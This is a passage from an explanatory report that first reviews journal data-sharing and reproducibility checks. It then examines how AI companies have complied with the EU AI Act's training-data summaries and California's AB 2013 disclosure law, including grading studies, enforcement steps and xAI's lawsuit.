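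A new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time as the policy, and authors who disliked sharing data may have sent their work to other journals. The team found no sign of this, since regular contributors kept publishing in *Cognition* and the number of articles grew. But they couldn't rule it out, because they had no way to detect potential new contributors who avoided the journal.

Some articles still lacked usable data, from which Hardwicke and colleagues concluded that the journal wasn't enforcing its policy consistently. Even so, data became more common and more usable, which is evidence against the claim that rules achieve little unless someone checks. This improvement also seems to conflict with Roche and colleagues' finding that a mandate made no difference to data quality in ecology. One possible reason is that *Cognition* explicitly asked for reusable data, which the Joint Data Archiving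 Policy did not clearly do.

Unchecked archived data did not always reproduce the published results. The team picked 35 articles with reusable datasets and tried to reproduce 1,324 published numbers, choosing simple analyses that a graduate student could do. They reproduced all the chosen numbers in 11 articles without help and in another 11 after writing to the authors. In the other 13, at least one number was still off by 10% or more, or the team lacked the information to calculate it. Only 5% of all the numbers were off by that much, and the team saw no clear sign that the errors overturned an article's conclusions. The most common problem was an inadequate explanation of the analysis, such as a failure to identify which participants the authors had excluded.

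### Rerunning the analysis before publication

Some journals in political science and economics try to catch these problems before a paper appears. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* employed a graduate student to run each author's code and compare the output with the manuscript. Eubank, who did this work for 24 papers between 2012 and 2015, reports in *Lessons from a Decade of Replications* (2016) that only four needed no changes. The code for 13 papers would not run without errors, and eight papers lacked the code for some results. For 14 papers, the authors' own code produced different results from those in the manuscript. Some differences were rounding errors, but others were serious, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign.

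The *American Journal of Political Science* pays outsiders to check the results in its papers. Under its *AJPS Verification Policy*, authors must supply enough material for others to verify every analytic result in an accepted paper. Staff at the Odum Institute, a social science centre at the University of North Carolina, rerun the quantitative analyses and send back anything that doesn't match. The journal's editor and two colleagues described the first 95 verified papers in Inside Higher Ed's *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?* Authors had to resubmit their files 1.7 times on average, usually because something was missing or a number differed slightly. Few papers had major flaws, but the editor and his colleagues reported that checking only that the files were there would have missed most of the problems.

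The American Economic Association runs the largest operation of this kind. Its data editor, Lars Vilhuber, set up a laboratory at Cornell University that now handles about 400 articles a year. The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* reports that the laboratory has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts. Undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all of the reproduction work. Most papers need no more than two rounds of checks.

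Analyses of confidential data are harder to check. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to supply their code even if they can't supply the raw data, but the laboratory can't run the code without the data. Seibold, an economist who used records from Germany's state pension fund, had to spend a week at the fund to rerun the analysis. The data editor's team checked the package manually and asked for changes, but didn't reproduce the results.

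### Completeness checks at *Management Science*

In June 2019, *Management Science* began to require data and code, and appointed volunteer editors to check that each package was complete. The editors try to run the code but don't compare the output with the paper. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2023), Fišar, Greiner and colleagues recruited several hundred researchers to find out how well this worked. The researchers tried to reproduce 419 articles published under the new policy and 40 earlier ones whose authors had volunteered their materials. They could not ask the authors for help.

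| Articles that reviewers fully or largely reproduced | Before the 2019 policy | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Of all articles, counting those without materials as failures | 6.6% | 67.5% |
| Of articles whose authors supplied materials | 55% | 67.5% |
| Of articles whose data and software the reviewers could also access | 76% | 95% |

The first row shows a very large improvement, mostly because only 42 of 334 authors had supplied anything before. Among articles with materials, the difference shrinks to about 12 percentage points and could be due to chance. The difference is larger in the last row, but that comparison includes only 29 of the earlier articles, whose authors volunteered and may have taken extra care.

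The 95% figure is also a slightly optimistic estimate. Two reviewers independently examined many of the articles, and Fišar and colleagues used the more favourable verdict. Using the less favourable one gives 91%, still far above what most earlier audits in economics had found.

Reviewers couldn't get all the data for 29% of the articles under the policy, often because a company owned the data or sold access by subscription. Some authors had included a log of what their code produced when they ran it, which reviewers could compare with the paper. Of the articles reviewers couldn't test, 60% were consistent with a log. This comparison catches copying mistakes, but it relies on the author's own record of the run.

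Fišar and colleagues compare their result with an earlier audit of the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, which had checked its authors' packages only cursorily. Among papers with accessible data, students in that audit fully reproduced 42% and partly reproduced another 43%. Since partial reproduction may be a lower bar than "largely reproduced", completeness checks may have helped at *Management Science*. But the students had less experience than Fišar's reviewers, many of whom were professors, and the papers came from different fields.

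### What checks cost

The time needed depends on how much the checker does and how good the author's files are.

| Where | What the checker did | Time per paper |
|---|---|---|
| *The American Naturalist* | Compared the archive with the manuscript and wrote a report | About 45 minutes |
| *Management Science* audit | Reran the authors' code and compared the results | Median of 4 hours |
| *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* | Ran the code and compared the results | About 6 hours |
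| *American Journal of Political Science* | Reran the analysis and prepared the files for release | About 8 hours |
| *Cognition* audit | Rebuilt part of the analysis, usually without the authors' code | 2–4 hours if it worked, 5–25 hours if it didn't |

Eubank put the cost of a check at roughly $180, so a journal publishing 50 empirical papers a year would spend about $9,000, although complicated papers cost more to check and wages have risen since 2015. The bigger burden for authors is delay. Verification at the *American Journal of Political Science* added a median of 53 days before publication, and Science Editor (2019) later reported an average of 50 to 65 days. Much of that time passes while authors correct their files.

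Even well-funded journals may struggle to keep checking. The Midwest Political Science Association pays for verification at the *American Journal of Political Science*, whose editor acknowledged that other journals might be unable to afford it. The AEA Data Editor expects the American Economic Association to cut the budget in coming years, and Cornell already contributes tuition waivers and computing time. *Management Science* relies on volunteers, so it checks only whether materials are complete.

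### Did checking cause the improvement?

The comparisons between years can't show on their own whether checking caused the gains. *Management Science* introduced its rule and its checkers together, so either could have produced the gain there. Fišar and colleagues also warn against a causal reading because authors' attitudes may have changed and old code may fail on new software. The *Cognition* comparison has the most convincing design, but it mainly tests the effect of a rule, not of checking. Choosing at random which papers to check would have isolated the effect of checking, but none of these journals did so.

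We get better evidence by following individual papers through a check. At the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, 20 of 24 packages had faults that the authors had to correct before publication. The author and the research were the same before and after, so a general shift towards openness can't explain why the faults disappeared. Most authors probably wouldn't have found the faults without the check, since they had already submitted what they thought was the final version. Checking clearly improved these packages, although the checkers themselves judged when a package was good enough.

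It is less clear that the prospect of a check makes authors more careful. Authors at the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* knew that someone would run their code, and most still submitted packages with faults. Authors at the *American Journal of Political Science* also knew, and the vast majority had to resubmit. Some authors probably take more care. Seibold, for example, found a small error while preparing files for the *American Economic Review* and told the editor. But most of the visible improvement came after a checker told authors exactly what was wrong, and they could usually fix it easily. We would expect this if many authors archive badly because they don't know what a good archive needs or don't notice what theirs lacks.

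The lack of checking therefore only partly explains why compliance stayed low. Rules increased sharing at *Ecology Letters* and *Cognition* before anyone checked thoroughly, and authors make mistakes even when they expect a check. But without a check, those mistakes usually stay in the published archive.

Authors who object to checks can also publish elsewhere. The editor of the *American Journal of Political Science* admitted that some may have stopped submitting to it. A prestigious journal can impose checks and still attract plenty of good papers, but other journals may not be able to.

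### What a successful check can miss

Rerunning a paper's code can't reveal invented data, because the code runs as well on invented data as on real data. Science Editor used the saying "garbage in, garbage out" to sum up this problem.

An honest analysis can also be reproducible and wrong. Bolnick and colleagues describe a paper in *The American Naturalist* whose main finding rested on an incorrectly performed statistical test. A co-author discovered the error by reanalysing the data that the lead author had posted on Dryad, and the journal retracted the paper. Rerunning the original code would have repeated the mistake. The journal's data editors will mention such errors if they notice them, but looking for them isn't part of their job.

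Researchers usually clean their raw data before analyzing them, for instance by removing participants or combining categories, and they can make mistakes at this stage too. If they archive only the cleaned data, a checker can't examine those decisions. In an audit cited by Fišar and colleagues, Gertler, Galiani and Romero reproduced 37% of 203 economics papers, but only 14% when they started from the raw data.

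Archives still help investigators who later have a specific suspicion. In one case that Bolnick and colleagues describe, investigators found similar data behind two supposedly unrelated papers, and journals retracted both. *Ecology* had no archiving policy until fairly recently, so when other journals began retracting one researcher's papers, it had no archived data to check the papers it had published by the same person.

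## How AI companies have complied with the EU's training-data summary

AI companies had to start publishing training-data summaries in the EU on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not penalise them for ignoring the rule until a year later. Seven months after the rule took effect, the leading companies had published nothing that met it, though all of them have published summaries since. Researchers who grade these summaries give most of the big companies a C for openness and a D+ for usefulness.

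### What providers must disclose

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. That wording doesn't specify a length, so providers must follow a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The requirement also applies to developers who release their models under open-source licences, although they are exempt from some of the Act's other duties.

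The template is a form with three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and its model, gives the date the model reached the EU market, and names any existing model it modified. It also states the date it last collected data and ticks a size band for each kind of data.

| Kind of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
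| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

A token is a word or part of a word. The bands are so wide that one model in the middle band for text could have been trained on 10,000 times as many tokens as another.

The second section covers where the data came from, and the detail required varies a lot by source.

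| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, types of site, and a list of the main domains |
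| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Anything else | A description, for example of books it scanned or examples it paid people to write |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that went into the model. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. The provider ranks the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that crawled 200,000 domains, for example, would have to list 20,000 of them, whereas a small company would have to list 1,000.

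This list covers only sites that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset. A provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl would therefore have no domains to list, and a newspaper would have to search Common Crawl to find out whether its articles were in the training data.

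In the third section, the provider describes how it handled the data. EU copyright law lets companies mine text and images unless the rightsholder has opted out, so the provider must explain how it respected opt-outs. It must also describe how it kept out illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. A general description is enough for both.

The Commission set these different levels of detail to protect trade secrets. Providers can say very little about licensed data, on the reasoning that rightsholders who signed a contract already know about it. Providers never have to reveal the exact mix of sources. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that they tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

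A provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, in a clearly visible place on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. One summary can cover several models if it names them all and the answers would be the same for each. If a provider further trains an existing model, the new summary can cover just the added data and link to the original summary.

### Criticisms of the template

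The think tank Open Future, which had drafted a stricter template with the Mozilla Foundation, was disappointed with the official one. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso singled out the wording of the domain rule. Providers must list the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities" (text, images, audio and video). A company could read this as one combined ranking. If most of its data were text, the sites that supplied its images or video might never appear, even though the model needed them to learn to handle pictures. Open Future's own draft had required a separate list for each kind of data. The official template also doesn't specify how to measure size, so the company can choose. A ranking by file size would favour video sites, while a ranking by tokens might favour text. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement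 for AI models sparks confusion*, reported the same two uncertainties.

Warso also objected to the general descriptions. A company could technically comply by writing that it had used state-of-the-art filters to remove illegal content, without giving readers any useful information. Rightsholders were unhappy too. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists joined other media and creative groups in criticising the final version.

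Some of these complaints are about the Act itself. Its recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", which limited how much the Commission could demand. But the Commission could have avoided the ambiguity over domains, which leaves companies as much room for interpretation as vague journal policies left authors.

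### A year without enforcement

The duty applies to models that companies put on the EU market from 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why they can't recover the information. Open Future worried that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. By December 2025, Google had launched Gemini 3, and Mistral, a French company, had launched its third generation of models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything the three companies had published about the training data, a short passage each. OpenAI said that GPT-5 had learned from public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice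 for general-purpose AI, so they almost certainly knew about their duties under the Act.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe a systematic search for training-data summaries that they made in January 2026. They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked the companies' legal pages, model pages and technical reports, but found none. When they widened the search to less prominent developers, they found four summaries, from the AI platform Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, a Polish project called SpeakLeash, and Bria AI, which makes image models. They also counted a document from Microsoft because it resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

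In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. That explanation might have been reasonable in August 2025, but by January the template had been public for six months and a volunteer project had filled it in. Mistral did not reply to Euractiv.

In March 2026, when the leading companies still had no summaries, the researchers argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams could produce them, well-funded companies could too. They suspected the companies were taking advantage of the gap between the duty and its enforcement. Warso and her colleague Paul Keller agreed, and compared the situation to a game of chicken in which each company waited for another to publish first.

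Warso and Keller also suggested that the companies might not want to reveal how similar their data were. If every large developer had trained on nearly everything it could get from the public web, their lists of domains would be almost the same. This is speculation, since no leading company had published a list, but it would explain why companies stayed silent even though the summaries would reveal few real secrets. Lawsuits are another likely reason, because a company facing copyright claims has little to gain by naming the sites it copied.

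### From 5 summaries to 80

The AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the search. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. The lab keeps its *GPAI Training Transparency* page up to date with the latest figures.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Share with a summary |
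|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The share is the number of summaries found divided by the number of models that the researchers believe need one, which is 39 ÷ (39 + 20) in August and 80 ÷ (80 + 46) in December. The number of summaries doubled, but the number missing grew slightly faster. Companies keep releasing models, and each release that needs its own summary adds to the total whether or not the company publishes one, so a company could publish more summaries every month and still not catch up.

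There is no official list of models that need a summary, so researchers at the AI Accountability Lab decide which models belong on theirs, and they describe the result as preliminary. OpenAI, for instance, has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a full separate summary for Sol if it were only a modified version of Luna. It treated them as separate models, partly because both are advanced enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on risk.

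Other choices make the share look higher than it probably is. In August the researchers reported finding no summary from several Chinese companies that had recently released models, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Moonshot. The December list of missing summaries includes no models from these four companies. Adding ten such models would lower the share to 59%. OpenAI's GPT-5 is on neither list, although it came out after the duty began.

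The 80 summaries also include about a dozen for Microsoft models released before August 2025, such as Phi-1 from 2023. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these early, but they weren't due until 2027, so they don't help measure how many of the summaries already due have appeared. Without them, the share would be about 60%.

Compliance looks better when counted by company. The AI Accountability Lab lists 32 providers, of which 28 have published at least one summary. The other four, IBM, Writer, ServiceNow and the Italian company Almawave, account for only 10 of the 46 missing summaries. The remaining 36 are for models from companies that have published a summary for another model. Google is responsible for 14 of these, including those for its Veo video model and several versions of Gemini.

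Few of the companies on the list are refusing outright. Most know about the template and have filled it in at least once, but they haven't covered all their models. Some of these gaps might disappear if companies named more models on their existing summaries. Google publishes one document for a whole family of models, and the researchers complain that it does so even when the models' training differs significantly. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for related models, and these often show important differences.

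### How the researchers grade a summary

Counting summaries shows only how many were filed, so Blankvoort and colleagues also developed a way to grade their contents. They divided the template into 242 measures, such as whether the summary gives the provider's name and whether it gives contact details. The section on crawled data has 46 measures, the most of any data source in the template, while the section on user data has only 14.

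An evaluator scores each measure 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or incomprehensible, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance, which is higher for key details about data sources than for optional background. Questions that don't apply don't count, so a company that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving the rest of the synthetic-data section blank.

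The scores are averaged into two grades, transparency and usefulness, each from A+ to F. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines how easily people can find and navigate the document (accessibility) with how well its intended readers can understand it. In the terms used for journals, transparency is closest to completeness and usefulness is closest to usability.

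By early December the researchers had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Only six earned an A or A+ for transparency, all from the European developers Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. Another 46 got a C or C+. Grades for usefulness were lower, with 27 summaries at D+ or below.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
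| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The template may have been easier for the small open developers to fill in. Bria AI used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. Most of the measures for crawled data and user data didn't apply to the early summaries from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, apparently because both reported using neither. SpeakLeash did use crawled data, and its summary scored lowest for usefulness in that section, at 51%. A company that has crawled much of the web and trained on its users' conversations has many more questions to answer, and its answers are more likely to lead to lawsuits.

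Microsoft's early document for its Phi-4 model scored zero for crawled data. Microsoft did not answer whether it had trained on public data, writing instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, still the worst result of all.

A low grade doesn't necessarily mean a company broke the law. The researchers scored optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteered more, so a summary with every required detail could still lose marks. They chose the weights themselves, without consulting providers or rightsholders. For the first five summaries, one researcher did the scoring and another checked it, which is less reliable than two people scoring separately. The researchers are also not neutral about the rule. Mozilla funded the work and employs Gahntz, and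 it had helped draft the stricter template that the Commission didn't adopt.

The grades also can't establish whether a summary is true. One measure is called correctness, but the researchers have only the public document to work from. A company that falsely said it had not trained on users' conversations would get full marks for a clear answer and could skip the follow-up questions.

### What the summaries leave out

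The template requires a list of the main domains crawled, but as of August the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled. This is the biggest omission, and it is clear without relying on the grades. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the researchers found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary that would help settle the matter.

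Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers. A website owner who knows a crawler's name can block it, so a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of the next model needs these names more than it needs a record of the last model's training data.

Most providers stated that they had used Common Crawl but not which version. The archive is updated regularly and each version contains different pages, so nobody can check whether a given page was included without knowing the version. It is unclear whether omitting the version breaks the rule. The template requires the name of each large public dataset and a link to it, and a company could argue that "Common Crawl" is a name. However, the Commission's instructions refer to "snapshots" of Common Crawl, which suggests that the Commission had particular versions in mind.

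Other answers were too vague to use. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, so readers can't tell when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which doesn't establish whether it did. The section on illegal content in the summary for xAI's Grok described no measures to remove child sexual abuse material. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources now at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

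The researchers found summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral on dedicated pages, but only after a lot of manual searching. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The Commission's notice requires summaries to be in a clearly visible place, so making them this hard to find is a failure to comply. Some of the missing summaries may exist but not have been found. Blankvoort and colleagues have proposed that the AI Office collect all the summaries on one website, which would solve the problem cheaply and show who hadn't filed.

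The AI Accountability Lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations", but the summaries are only indirect evidence of that motive. Still, ignorance is a weaker excuse for these companies than it was for ecologists, because a company with a legal department can understand a request for a list of domains, and it knows which sites its own crawlers visited.

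### The AI Office's first requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on persuasion, through what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The law firm WSGR reported that these remain the Office's preferred first step. If they fail, the Office can require documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026).

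The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. Separately, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety.

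Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had been contacted. Judging from her description, the Commission chose which companies to write to mainly by checking whose summaries were missing, so a company that had posted a thin summary and answered its emails might not have received a letter.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission sends another, and can impose a fine if the company ignores that too. WSGR warns that inaccurate answers can also lead to fines. The maximum fine for breaking the disclosure rule itself is 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

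Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August and took the letters as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter a great deal, because an employee might know a summary is false when no outsider could tell.

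The Commission then turned to safety. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first real test of the rules as being about safety incidents, not training data. In November, Uuk summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with every step the law allows, up to fines and removal from the market. In early December, the AI Office was still looking into the summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab, but no fine for a missing or inadequate summary had been reported.

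### Did enforcement make companies publish?

The timing suggests that the possibility of fines increased compliance. In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish a summary began, none of the leading companies had published one. By 7 August, several had. Companies published about five summaries a month between January and August and about ten a month from then until December, or about eight a month excluding Microsoft's older models. The legal duty was the same throughout, but companies could now be fined.

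Most of the first wave of summaries must have appeared before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. If enforcement was the cause, companies were responding to a date they knew was coming. That is plausible, because lawyers prepare for deadlines, but several other things were happening at the same time.

The most important explanation is that companies were releasing new models. A company must publish a summary when it puts a model on the market, so the number of summaries would have grown with the number of models even if companies had been no more willing to comply. The share of models with summaries held steady between August and December, which fits this explanation. We can't check whether it was also steady before August, because the researchers didn't count missing summaries in January.

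Companies also had more time to learn what the template required, and after the first few had published, the others had examples to copy and less reason to fear being the only one to publish. Researchers and journalists were naming companies that had published nothing, and the AI Office was talking to providers in private. Some of the increase may come from better searching, since the researchers learned where companies put these documents and invited readers to send in any they had missed. They probably didn't overlook summaries from all six leading companies in January, though, because Open Future had found none from OpenAI, Google or Mistral a month earlier.

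Individual companies' records offer a slightly better test. Anthropic has published summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and every later Opus model on the researchers' list, but not for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6, though the researchers believe all three need one. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, has published a summary for FLUX.3 but for none of the four FLUX.2 models on the list. Both companies evidently know how to complete the form. If they mainly feared a fine, we would expect them to fill the gaps, which would take little work. Instead, they seem to have made the summary part of launching a new model and assumed that nobody would pursue them over the old ones.

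There is even less sign that enforcement has improved what the summaries contain. The typical grades in August were C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness, and they were much the same in December. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, have a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft has improved a little. The summaries for its two earlier image models got a D+ for usefulness, and the summary for its latest got a C. We would expect this if companies believed the AI Office was checking whether a summary existed but not yet whether it was any good.

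The 2 August 2027 deadline for older models will be a cleaner test of compliance. Those models are already on the market, so new releases can't inflate the numbers, and the AI Office will be able to enforce the duty from the day it applies to them.

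## How AI companies have complied with California's training-data law

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), requires much of the same information as the EU's rule, but it provides no form for companies to use, assigns no regulator to check their statements and sets no penalty of its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all published statements within about two weeks of the deadline, when none of them had published an EU summary. They disclosed very little, and xAI has sued to avoid disclosing more.

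### What the law requires

The law applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). It covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. Retraining or fine-tuning a model counts as a modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs. Developers had to post documentation about their training data on their websites by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and for defence systems available only to the federal government. The law makes no allowance for small companies, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model for the public seems to have the same duty as OpenAI.

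The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers 12 topics, but the law doesn't define "high-level". The vagueness was partly deliberate. An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset, but legislators softened it because detailed disclosures might help rivals work out what data a company had used, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. The firm thinks that one summary of all the datasets arguably defeats the law's purpose, though it expects some developers to claim that this is enough. Three weeks before the deadline, Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) warned clients that it was unclear whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough.

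If a company ignores the law, the state's attorney general could probably sue under California's general law against unfair competition. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the attorney general had neither sued on these grounds nor issued any guidance. The state may be planning to check compliance, however. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the state's Justice Department had requested money to monitor and enforce the law, but described enforcement only as a possibility.

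### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. The table compares it with the 12 topics in the law. The ratings are rough judgements, and some are debatable.

| What the law asks | OpenAI's answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Vague |
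| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" | Vague |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | Specific |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Specific |
| Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright" | Vague |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | No direct answer, only that it "partner[s] with third parties" | Missing |
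| Whether they include personal information | Some "may" | Vague |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers) | Some "may" | Vague |
| Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy | Vague |
| When the data were collected | From about 2018, and still continuing | Specific |
| When the developer first used them | 2021 | Specific |
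| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes | Specific |

Even OpenAI's specific answers are less informative than they look, because each one covers all its systems together. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers. A reader can't tell which datasets went into which model, or whether the data for an image generator differ from the data for a chatbot. In the EU, by contrast, OpenAI filed a form, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that covers only one model and its later updates.

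Several of the vague answers are to yes-or-no questions. For example, the law requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and for a company that has trained on trillions of tokens the answer is surely yes. Admitting this would not reveal a trade secret, since every rival already assumes it, but it might be awkward in court. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported that on 8 December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer argued before California legislators against a further requirement that developers tell copyright holders whether their work had been used to train a model.

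### What Anthropic and others disclosed

Anthropic's document is longer than OpenAI's and covers the topics one by one. The law firm Goodwin compared the two in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company named any datasets. Anthropic disclosed that it uses a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI didn't explain how it collects public data.

Anthropic was less specific than OpenAI about size and dates. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston quotes Anthropic's statement that it trained on "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Johnston thinks the true number is at least 10,000 times higher, given that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic's statement is misleading, but it may not be false, because 15 trillion is also "billions".

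Anthropic referred readers to each model's technical report for the dates when it collected public data. Johnston didn't find these dates in the report for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest model. He also found nothing in the report or in Anthropic's disclosure about when the company first used its datasets. Anthropic said its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset.

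Johnston also doubts that the document is complete. Anthropic hired someone in 2024 to obtain and scan books on a huge scale, but scanned books don't clearly fit the sources the document describes, unless an outside company did the scanning. The document also doesn't mention the pirated books revealed in a copyright lawsuit. Johnston could spot these gaps only because the facts were already public.

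An AI detector classified all of Anthropic's disclosure as AI-written, and the PDF's title still included the word "draft". When Johnston asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a vague disclosure for an imaginary company, some phrases in the result were nearly identical to Anthropic's. This suggests that a company could produce such a document without looking at its data, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped an internal review. Johnston still thought Anthropic's disclosure might be the best from the leading companies.

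xAI posted its disclosure on 30 December 2025, inside a document called the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI, and Johnston found it about as vague as the others. A smaller developer had filed even earlier. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), dated 22 December, goes through the topics in order and states plainly that some of its data are licensed.

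The law firm Goodwin reported in mid-January that other developers had published nothing. It missed Google's and Meta's disclosures, so we can't use its report to determine whether either company had published by then. Without a central register, even lawyers who follow the law closely can struggle to check whether a developer has published a disclosure.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI had sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the day before it posted its disclosure. It then asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

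xAI first argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law takes its property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property. xAI claimed as trade secrets the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. For example, if a rival learned that xAI had trained on an unusual source of legal documents, the rival could get the same documents and erase xAI's advantage. In its complaint, xAI objected to naming any source "beyond the Internet writ large", as Goodwin noted.

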